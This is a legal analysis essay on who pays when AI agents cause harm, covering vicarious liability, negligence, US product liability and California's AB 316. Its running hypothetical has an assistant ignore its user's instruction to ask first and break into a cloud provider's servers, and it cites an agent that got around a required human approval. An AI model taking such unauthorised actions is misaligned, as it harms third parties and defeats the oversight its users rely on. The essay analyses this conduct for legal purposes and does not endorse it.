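This would create a new kind of legal entity for a fairly modest purpose. An AI agent with duties but no property could not pay damages, so the deployer would have to pay, and a legislature could make the deployer liable directly without creating a new entity. Courts would also have to decide what reasonable care means for software. O'Keefe sees it as an advantage that lawmakers could later give AI agents rights as well as duties, but legislators who have recently banned AI personhood, as Tennessee's have, may well see that as a reason to refuse.

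The other way is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This "fictive" approach, as O'Keefe calls it, requires no new legal status for software. O'Keefe compares it to the way people can call the King of England's actions lawful or unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution.

O'Keefe's main objection to comparing an AI agent with a human is that AI agents may soon do things no human can, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, talking to hundreds of people at once, or erasing their own memories. A jury would struggle to decide whether a reasonable person would have supervised 500 copies of herself more closely. The comparison also doesn't work for a law that applies only to AI agents, since no human could break it. And because the employer rule covers only actual torts, it would have to be changed to cover conduct that would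 be a tort if a human had done it.

That last problem is the easiest to solve. A legislature could make deployers liable for harm that would have been tortious if a human employee had caused it, which is a smaller change than giving software legal duties. The comparison with a human works well enough for an assistant that uses websites and files designed for people. It fits less well when several AI agents work in parallel, and the fit will probably get worse.

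### Can software be careless?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, is nevertheless sceptical of vicarious liability for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) sees little difficulty with intentional wrongs, because an AI agent that hires a hitman in pursuit of a goal has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Carelessness is harder to judge because a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any intelligible reasoning that a court could call unreasonable.

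Some scholars would compare the model's error rate with that of competent humans. Ramakrishnan objects that if nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, their error rate is roughly the model's own. The model can then never fall below the standard, and a patient it misdiagnoses can never show that it was "negligent." For a general-purpose AI agent, there may be no group to compare it with. If a household assistant malfunctions and the house burns down, it is unclear whether its record should be compared with that of human housekeepers, other assistants built on the same model, or all AI agents that run homes.

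Ramakrishnan is right that averages make a poor test, but courts do not judge human employees by averages either. The driver who ran the red light was negligent on that occasion, even after 20 years without an accident. A practice is not reasonable just because a whole profession follows it, since English courts also ask whether the professional opinion behind it withstands logical analysis. If the household assistant left a heater running against a curtain, a court could find that careless without statistics. The objection does succeed when the agent gives a wrong answer, such as missing a tumour, but no misstep can be identified. Liability in that case would be strict liability, and its supporters would have to defend it as such.

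Ramakrishnan also argues that courts should judge the developer's behaviour, not the model's. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court might find it negligent. If it took the answer from a database the developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably. In that case the developer would not be vicariously liable, even if the developer chose the database carelessly. This is a good reason to keep negligence alongside vicarious liability, but not to abandon vicarious liability.

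Ramakrishnan says that having both could distort incentives. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests even when checking users' identities would be safer, because better identity checks would not make the model itself any less "negligent." This distortion should be small if the developer is also liable for careless identity checks.

### The gap in remedies

Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one real advantage. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and it defrauds a stranger. A human fraudster would be liable, but a developer who carelessly released the agent ordinarily would not, because the stranger's loss is purely economic. Or a shop's "detention bot" might lock in an innocent customer it suspects of theft. The law generally protects people against intentional false imprisonment, but not against a developer whose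 carelessness led to it. Ramakrishnan calls such cases "remedial black holes." Vicarious liability would close many of them, because the company behind the AI agent would be liable for the fraud or imprisonment itself, rather than only for its own carelessness.

Ramakrishnan objects that vicarious liability would not close every gap in liability. An outside firm may have grossly failed to test the model, or a supplier may have provided bad training data, and neither is plausibly the AI agent's principal. That is true, but the rule for employers has the same limit. A college that trained a bookkeeper badly is not vicariously liable if the bookkeeper steals. The limit matters mainly when the company behind the AI agent cannot pay. Ramakrishnan would rather expand negligence liability, which can also cover the testing firm and the data supplier.

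### Alice's assistant as an employee

On the Taskforce's view of English law, the assistant committed no tort, so Z cannot use the employer rule to hold anyone liable for the assistant's own act. The result changes if a court or legislature adopts the hypothetical test, because a human assistant who broke into Z's servers to fetch a document would almost certainly have committed an intentional wrong against Z. Since the wrong would be intentional, the court would not need to judge whether the assistant was careless. Z's customers have a weaker case, because identity thieves took their money and even a human intruder might not be liable to them for that financial loss.

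The employer is harder to identify. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Anat Lior would allow for joint liability and for several principals, including the developer and the deployer. Huberman likewise counts both users and distributors as possible deployers. Alice chose the task, but Y looks more like the employer on most of the usual factors. It built the assistant, set its basic limits and sells its services, and it can spread the cost of an accident over all its customers. Alice resembles a cleaning company's customer, who would not normally be vicariously liable if the cleaner broke into the house next door.

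Y's position also depends on whether it keeps control of the assistant. Ramakrishnan points out that a model someone downloads and runs independently no longer acts on its developer's behalf. Y could make a similar argument if it had only published software that Alice ran on her own computer. A service that Y operates and updates is much closer to employment.

The link to the work is easier to establish. Yao compares an AI agent's "autonomous drift," where it departs from what anyone chose, to the old distinction between frolic and detour. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, which would be hard to treat as part of its job. Alice's assistant, by contrast, broke into Z's servers to fetch the document with the card details it needed for her booking. It did the job in a forbidden way, like the driver who speeds, so her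 instruction to ask first would probably not take the break-in outside the scope of its work. The reasoning in *Bushey* supports the same conclusion, since finding a way around obstacles is a characteristic risk of selling assistants that plan for themselves.

Under the hypothetical test, Z would have a good claim against Y without having to show that anyone at Y was careless. As English law stands, Z would have to prove that a human employee of Y did something wrong. For example, an engineer might have negligently left the assistant able to take high-impact actions before Alice had replied, and Y would be vicariously liable for that negligence.

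## Negligence: asking who failed to take reasonable care

A negligence claim over a human mistake, such as the engineer's at Y, concerns only what people and companies did, so Z need not show that the assistant itself committed a wrong or was anything like an employee.

### The human choices behind an AI agent

Before an AI agent does anything, people choose what to train the model on, how long to test it, which tools to connect, what permissions to grant and how closely to watch it. A court can compare each choice with what a reasonable person would have done, without having to decide what the software knew or wanted. *Can AI be sued?*, by the law firm Bristows, says English courts will consider the quality of the data, the testing, the design of the safeguards and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all.

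The first lawsuits over chatbots already take this form. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, the estate alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch before Google. If the estate proves that, a jury could find that OpenAI was careless in setting that schedule, regardless of what happened inside the model.

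Courts also adapted negligence to a dangerous new machine when cars arrived. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* describes how courts throughout the common-law world "stretched" the requirement of fault to deal with car accidents. By 1984 the New South Wales Law Reform Commission thought the requirement had lost much of its original meaning in those cases. This history suggests that judges can cope with AI agents too, but it shouldn't reassure careful defendants, because courts coped with cars partly by finding fault where a stringent reading of the standard would have found none.

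### The Taskforce's view of English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce limits its July 2026 statement to harm that nobody caused deliberately. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous," a definition that the law firm A&O Shearman calls deceptively simple in *AI liability*. Most of the difficulties the Taskforce sees come from that autonomy: outputs are hard to predict from inputs, reasoning is opaque and users have limited control. It concludes that English courts have handled comparable problems with earlier technologies. It expects contract to settle most disputes within the supply chain and negligence to cover most of the rest.

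This is a forecast, since the Taskforce acknowledges that nobody appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet, according to the Law Gazette. The forecast still deserves some weight because English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

The Taskforce thinks a developer's duty depends largely on how specific its product is. A company that sells a tool to help radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that someone further down the chain failed to test properly. A&O Shearman describes the companies that build applications on such models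 as a "squeezed middle," because they may be liable to their customers but unable to pass the cost on to the model's developer.

A developer is rarely liable when a stranger misuses its model, and the more general the model, the more extreme the facts would have to be to make the developer liable. The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because a misused AI model could do much more damage than a knife.

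The statement is less protective when AI agents act on their own. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable." Pinsent Masons infers that more autonomy increases the developer's risk of liability. But the Taskforce also accepts, in A&O Shearman's summary, that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law. These views can both be right, because giving an AI agent more freedom is riskier, which makes carelessness easier to argue, but also leaves more room for acts that nobody could have foreseen.

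### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many American scholars want to replace negligence with stricter rules for AI developers. Ramakrishnan would keep it as the main rule, chiefly because it covers so much. The same general-purpose model can chat, write code or shop. It can also do harm before anyone buys it, for example if it escapes from an internal test or thieves steal it because the developer's security was poor. A general duty of reasonable care can cover all of these events, while rules designed for products on sale or employees at work cover only some.

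Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would lead developers to restrict useful abilities. For example, a user may ask for code that could help attack or defend a computer network. If the developer had to pay for every attack but received only a small part of the benefit to defenders, it would make its system refuse too many harmless requests. Under negligence, a court can weigh those benefits when deciding whether releasing the ability was reasonable.

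Another argument for negligence is that it can encourage caution even when a disaster would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, and the company would then survive.

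These two arguments matter less for Alice's assistant. Society gains nothing from an assistant that breaks into servers, and a large developer could afford to compensate Z. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully designed strict liability rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid the objection about lost benefits. The case for negligence in malfunctions therefore depends mostly on its breadth and on whether courts can make fault easier to prove.

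The law professor Gabriel Weil raises a more basic objection. Courts usually look for a precaution that the defendant should have taken, and Weil argues that there is none when an AI agent does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite that risk can itself be careless, and cites *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid, one of the judges, said that if people could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

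The woman lost her case, however, because a ball was so unlikely to hit someone in the road. Ramakrishnan's reply therefore works well for a model that might cause a catastrophe. It is less convincing for an assistant that books thousands of classes without incident and then breaks into one server, because a court might decide that the benefits justified releasing it.

### Whether anyone owed Z a duty

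IMDA's group generally agreed that the first part of the duty test was met, because carelessness by any company behind the assistant could foreseeably harm Z and the people whose documents leaked. Proximity is harder to establish because Y had no dealings with Z, and a duty to protect Z could look like a duty to everyone.

One answer members suggested was that companies that sell AI agents intend them for large-scale use, and customers expect the companies to fix security flaws after the sale. Another was that a company with more control over what an agent does has more reason to think about the people it might harm. The Taskforce similarly says that an application developer is more likely to take on a duty if it has sent out updates to address risks.

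Although this seems to punish companies for fixing their products, A&O Shearman thinks they have little incentive to stop, because withholding updates makes accidents more likely and may breach a duty they already owe.

Another obstacle is that Z and its customers probably suffered pure economic loss, which courts are reluctant to compensate. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly. The New York court denied recovery because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

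One of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases resembles Z's. A malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a company's online database without damaging it, and the company has to pay for an investigation and better protection. A human who did this might have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, but ordinary tort law gives the company no remedy for the same conduct.

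Ramakrishnan would fill this gap with a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human took them. A general duty to prevent financial loss would go too far, and might even expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former student committed fraud online.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support for such a duty. New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that fraud was a particular risk. The comparison with a developer is strongest when the developer's own tests have revealed a tendency to deceive or get around restrictions, and weaker when thorough tests found nothing. Z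 would also need a court to extend the duty to Y as system provider, and Ramakrishnan suggests that companies other than the developer might owe only a narrower duty.

### What each party could have done

To decide whether anyone had breached a duty, IMDA's group asked what each party controlled and what it could have done with that control.

The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions more reliably, added safeguards against illegal acts, and told Y about remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model failed to ask for confirmation. The developer would have a good defence if it had tested whether the model ignored requests to ask first and had warned Y, but a weak one if it knew this sometimes happened and told nobody.

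The tool provider faces the least risk of liability, because its software correctly carried out the model's click instructions. Z might have a claim against it if the assistant used a website with a reputation for harmful activity, because the provider could perhaps have blocked that site.

Y is the most exposed to a negligence claim. It could have tested whether the finished assistant followed instructions and whether it tended to take illegal or unsafe actions, and it could have given Alice better ways to supervise the assistant. The model might not follow Alice's written request to ask first. Ordinary code can enforce a limit more reliably, for example by blocking certain actions until the user presses a button. If Y could have added such a block cheaply but left users to rely on written requests, Z would have a strong argument that Y was careless.

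Y would answer that an assistant that keeps stopping for approval is of little use. IMDA's paper describes a compromise in which the assistant does routine tasks freely and needs a human's approval only for significant actions. That helps if the software can recognize a dangerous action, but a break-in may consist of many small steps that each look routine.

Y also warned users that its assistant might act unexpectedly. This can count as evidence of care, and some members of IMDA's group thought it might limit the duty of care itself. But Z never saw the warning, and it gave Alice no information about break-ins. It is also unclear what Y could have included in a more useful warning, because a general-purpose assistant can go wrong in so many ways.

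Alice probably took reasonable care. For a product marketed to the general public, IMDA's group proposed comparing her with a "reasonable non-technical user," and she did more than many such users would. She could have stayed up to watch the assistant, but there would be little point in giving it a task that starts at midnight if users had to do that every time.

Z's own conduct could reduce its damages. Under English law on contributory negligence, a court can lower the award if the victim was partly at fault, though this never defeats the claim completely. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it is hazardous and avoidable. Z had industry-standard security, so a reduction seems unlikely, but that could change as AI agents become more common. IMDA's group discussed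 whether companies like Z should have to take measures aimed specifically at agents, such as tests that only a human can pass.

### Which failure caused the loss

Z must also show that the carelessness caused the break-in. Suppose the developer trained the model badly and Y left out an approval step. Each might argue that the other's mistake would have caused the break-in anyway. Under the usual "but for" test, both arguments could succeed, leaving Z without compensation even though both defendants were careless.

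The Taskforce's final statement offers a way around this. As Mishcon de Reya explains, English law sometimes accepts a "material contribution" to the damage. The rule can apply when several parties each broke a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Courts already use it for industrial disease and clinical negligence, and the Supreme Court has recently endorsed it as a more general principle. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases from the rule.

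The rule would help Z only against parties that were careless, and Z would also need evidence that each failure contributed to this break-in. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and no one could show scientifically which exposure had caused the disease. The court went further than this rule and accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk of injury. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied that exception outside personal injury, although some lawyers argue that they should.

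The assistant's written reasoning would help Alice if a court could trust it, because it suggests that the assistant understood her instruction and disregarded it. A better-worded instruction might therefore have made no difference.

### Whether anyone had to foresee a break-in

An AI agent's unpredictability causes the most disagreement over the last element, remoteness. *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) illustrates the rule that only the type of harm need be foreseeable. Workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so the boy won.

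IMDA's paper applies the same reasoning to an AI agent that trades for a company. The company may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will cause financial loss, perhaps through bad trades. On this view, a defendant can't avoid liability just because it did not foresee how the agent would cause the loss.

The outcome then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. Almost any accident would count as foreseeable if the harm is "financial loss", but almost none would if it is "loss from a break-in at a cloud provider during a gym-class booking". IMDA's group thought it arguable that the hacking was an abnormal and disproportionate step for a personal assistant. Z could reply that this objection concerns the method, and that disruption to an online service is a foreseeable result of letting software operate websites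 unsupervised. The Taskforce's formula doesn't settle the dispute, because it turns on whether "acts of the kind" were foreseeable, which brings some of the method back into the test.

Some members of IMDA's group argued instead that an agent's unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable, because everyone who builds or uses AI agents knows that they sometimes behave unexpectedly. They also said that companies choose how much freedom to give an agent, for instance when they let it control a web browser, and should therefore accept the consequences of that choice.

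The objection to this argument is that it has no obvious limit. If knowing that "something might go wrong" is enough, the foreseeability requirement excludes no harm. The argument would also count against Alice, because Y had warned her that her assistant might do unexpected things.

That reply is correct about remoteness but overstates the danger to defendants. Foreseeability alone does not make Y liable, because Z must still prove that Y failed to take reasonable care. Y could have expected some kind of trouble and still have taken every sensible precaution. If no precaution would have worked, Z can only argue that Y should not have sold the assistant, which raises the same difficulty as the cricket ground case.

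Z has a better argument than the general unpredictability of AI agents. One of IMDA's members described a real AI agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. The engineer was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way around the approval step. Alice's assistant did much the same while she was asleep. Once such incidents become known, a company that sells AI agents can reasonably expect that an agent may bypass approval when the approver is unavailable, and this behaviour is specific enough to test for and guard against. This argument would not make the company responsible for every strange thing an agent might do.

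Each publicized incident therefore makes the next similar one easier to foresee. The first victim of a new kind of failure may have no claim in negligence, and making someone pay for that loss would require strict liability.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California bars one version of the unpredictability defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, as Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff."

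It is simple, but probably less powerful than that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with the argument. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

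The final text preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. Defendants can also show that another person or entity was partly to blame. In a Californian version of Alice's case, Y could not escape liability by arguing that the assistant acted by itself, but it could use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. It could also blame the developer or Alice, but presumably not the assistant.

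AB 316 therefore prevents a company from using an AI agent's autonomy as a complete defense, which might matter with a jury that finds the idea of a rogue machine persuasive. But claimants must still prove every element of their case, according to the Judiciary Committee's analysis. Even the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it left claimants' burden of proof unchanged.

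### Proving carelessness without opening the model

Z may be able to prove a good deal without understanding the model's internal calculations. Test reports, permission settings and staff messages can show what a company knew and what it decided. The Taskforce says that if a defendant failed to keep relevant records, an English court can draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

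Experts can also rerun the task with different instructions or safeguards, which the Taskforce suggests as evidence of causation. Suppose they repeat Alice's booking 1,000 times, and the assistant breaks in 30 times with Y's actual settings but only 10 times with an approval step. The step prevents about two-thirds of break-ins, so it would more likely than not have prevented this one. If the assistant still broke in 20 times with the step, the step would prevent only about one-third, and Z would fail the "but for" test on this evidence, even if leaving out the step was careless.

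Such an experiment requires access to the same version of the model and a good replica of Z's servers as they were that night. A court might also hesitate to decide a single case based on frequencies.

Ramakrishnan would make fault easier to prove by letting a jury infer it from the AI's behaviour. Courts already allow this kind of inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the victim doesn't have to show exactly who mishandled it, because barrels rarely fall unless someone has been careless. Under the proposal, an AI model would count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. The claimant could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger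 version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

The break-in at Z would easily qualify. But it is fair to infer carelessness only if malfunctions like this usually result from it, and IMDA's group thought the break-in could have happened even if everyone had been careful. If such cases are common, juries will sometimes blame careful companies. Ramakrishnan accepts that the doctrine would make negligence somewhat more like strict liability in practice.

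Without it, claimants face a difficult and expensive investigation. The companies hold the code and may treat it as a trade secret. Even full access may not reveal the mistake, because there is no agreed standard for how much training data is enough or how varied it must be. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could manage these difficulties as they had managed earlier ones, while others thought AI posed much greater difficulties.

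Finding an expert witness may be hard too. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Testing organizations also need the developers' permission to examine their models, so they have a reason not to help someone who is suing those developers.

Liability can make evidence scarcer, because a developer that investigates a dangerous tendency creates documents that a claimant can later use against it. The developer may therefore prefer not to look. A court can hold a developer liable for failing to test, but only if the claimant can show that reasonable testing would have found the problem. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to check, before anyone is harmed, that developers are investigating these risks.

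## Product liability in the United States

A victim who cannot find out what a company did wrong may still be able to prove that its product was defective. American courts developed product liability partly for this reason. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle broke in a California waitress's hand. She won her negligence claim, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the bottler should have been liable even if it had taken every care. He reasoned that it could anticipate some dangers that its customers could not, and that it could insure against injuries and spread the cost through its prices. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, and most other states followed.

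### The case for treating an AI agent as a product

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, arguing that they resemble ordinary products more than most scholars assume. The company that makes an agent chooses the training data and builds the safeguards, so it can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than anyone else. Herbosch also sees the opacity of AI as a reason to hold the maker liable, because nobody else can easily find or fix a fault inside the model. Critics often cite the same opacity as a reason for entirely new law.

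Users would still be responsible for risks they understood. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient based only on GPT-5's analysis of the symptoms. A user's responsibility should grow with their ability to judge the danger, and Alice had little ability to do so.

Herbosch also concedes that heavy liability might delay useful technology. An early self-driving car, for example, may help make later ones safer, but its maker can't charge today's buyers for that future benefit. Herbosch therefore sees a strong argument in some cases for society to bear part of the risk. Unless a public fund pays for that part, however, the people who are injured will bear it.

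Z, the cloud provider in Alice's case, had never heard of the assistant that broke into its servers, but that alone would not defeat a product claim. In 1969, California's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders, such as a person hit by someone else's car because its axle was faulty.

### Three kinds of defect

An AI agent is not defective just because it made a mistake. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) follows the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, which recognizes three kinds of defect.

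A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a bottle with a hairline crack does. Liability for such a defect is fully strict because it applies even if the maker took all possible care.

A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every copy has it. Courts use two main tests, and some use both. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. The risk-utility test compares the product with a safer alternative. In the *Restatement*'s version, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that not using that design made the product "not reasonably safe."

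A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

The risk-utility test is close to a negligence test. Herbosch compares it to Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

California makes the test easier for claimants. Its standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires them to prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that they suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. Shifting the burden of proof to the defendant could matter a great deal in AI cases, because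 the developer usually has most of the evidence.

### The assistant that did not ask first

Alice's assistant probably did not have a manufacturing defect, even though Y, which sold it to her, certainly did not intend it to break into Z's servers without asking her. A manufacturing defect normally makes one copy different from the rest, and Alice's copy was presumably the same as everyone else's. The assistant's tendency to act without asking came from training, which courts would probably treat as part of the design.

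Herbosch would make the maker of a model strictly liable for harm caused by bad training data. If the "product" is only the finished model, its training data resembles a component, and flawed data resembles a faulty part. No court has adopted this view, and it would not cover every failure, because a model can also go wrong after training on good data. Flawed data is also hard to define. An example with the wrong label is clearly a mistake, but if the data contained too few cases of an assistant waiting for a sleeping user, deciding how many would have been enough is a judgment about design.

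Alice has a stronger case under the consumer expectations test. An ordinary user who writes "ask me first" expects the assistant to ask. Y would reply that its terms warned of unexpected behaviour, and Herbosch accepts that makers can shape what consumers expect. But a general warning in the terms of use is weak evidence that people expected the assistant to ignore a direct instruction.

Under the risk-utility test, the obvious alternative design is an approval button. Suppose the assistant breaks into a server once in every 200,000 tasks and does $300,000 of damage each time. The expected damage is $1.50 per task, so a button that stops two-thirds of the break-ins would save $1 per task. If the button costs 20 cents per task in development and lost time, Y should have included it. If it interrupts people so often that it costs $2 per task, the design without it passes the test and Z loses.

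In a real case, the two sides would dispute all of these figures, especially the frequency of a failure that may have happened only once. The *Restatement* also counts only foreseeable risks. If nobody could have foreseen a break-in, or no reasonable design would have prevented it, the claim fails, much as a negligence claim would.

Y's warning was too vague to tell Alice that a written request might not work. A better warning might have told her to use the assistant for tasks involving her card only while she was awake. But the *Restatement*'s commentary says that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design, so if the button was a reasonable option, Y could not rely on a better warning instead.

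Product liability has two other advantages for victims. It already has a version of the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan would bring into negligence, and it covers every business in the chain of distribution. If the defect was in the underlying model, Y could be liable for selling an assistant that contained it, even if Y could not have discovered the defect.

### Whether software is a product

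Product liability applies only if a court accepts that the assistant is a product. The *Restatement* defines products as "tangible personal property" sold for use or consumption, and includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. When software provides information, courts have sometimes treated it as a service, like professional advice. Herbosch thinks the argument that an AI agent is a service is especially persuasive when the maker runs the system itself and charges for the system's output, as Y may do, but still expects courts to classify AI agents as products.

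Ramakrishnan describes the law as unsettled. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a federal court in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a state court there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let the product liability claims go ahead.

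Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But Garcia had also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible, so she treated the app as a product for claims based on the defects. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

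This distinction should help victims of AI agents. A break-in is not an idea or an expression, so Z could sue over what the assistant did without arguing that words are a product. But an assistant that runs errands looks a lot like a service, which could make a product liability claim harder to win.

The companies agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, before it reached a jury, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the ruling confirms that courts are extending their reasoning about social media to standalone AI systems. The ruling offers limited support for that conclusion because it was one trial judge's decision at an early stage, when she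 had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

More rulings are likely to come from lawsuits against OpenAI. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). These cases are in California's state courts, where the 2023 social media decision went against treating platforms as products. However, that decision came from a trial court and does not bind other judges.

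In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself. The suit alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate its users, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the case should give way to a related one in state court, so the ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

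Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems count as products, as the EU has done in its product liability rules. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defects. Deployers could also be liable in some cases, such as when they substantially modify a system. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

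### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The closest case to reach a verdict involved a car partly driven by Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

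Tesla argued that Autopilot was never a substitute for the driver's attention. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that Tesla's own descriptions of the system made bold claims. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek.

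In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, and other groups urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, objecting to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the car industry. If the court agrees, Y might similarly argue that approval buttons were not standard for AI assistants.

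The jury's division of responsibility is bad for companies like Y. The jury put a third of the responsibility on Tesla even though McGee was supposed to be watching the road. Alice's assistant was supposed to work while she slept, so a jury would probably give her a much smaller share than McGee's.

But *Benavides* was a much easier product case than Z's would be, because a car is clearly a product and the victims were killed or seriously injured.

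### Losses that are only financial

Product liability covers harm to people and property. Under the economic loss rule, it does not cover pure economic loss, though an injured person can still claim lost wages. Herbosch notes that negligence law limits claims for pure economic loss in some cases, while product liability does so consistently.

The rule also excludes damage to the defective product itself. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the companies operating four oil tankers sued over turbines whose defects had damaged only the turbines. The Supreme Court rejected the product liability claims because a buyer can use its contract to protect itself against a product that doesn't perform as expected.

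That reasoning applies to the dental clinic whose AI agent ordered too many gloves, because the clinic chose its system provider and could have negotiated better terms or bought from someone else. It doesn't apply to Z, which had no contract with Y and no opportunity to make one. The usual justification for applying the rule to strangers is that financial losses can spread without limit. One server failure may interrupt thousands of businesses, each with customers of its own.

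Even if the assistant is a product with an obvious defect, Z's claim for downtime will probably fail, and so will the claims of customers who lost money to identity thieves. Z might have a stronger claim if the assistant had destroyed files, because Z could argue that data is property. The outcome would be uncertain, since courts developed the rule for physical goods such as turbines.

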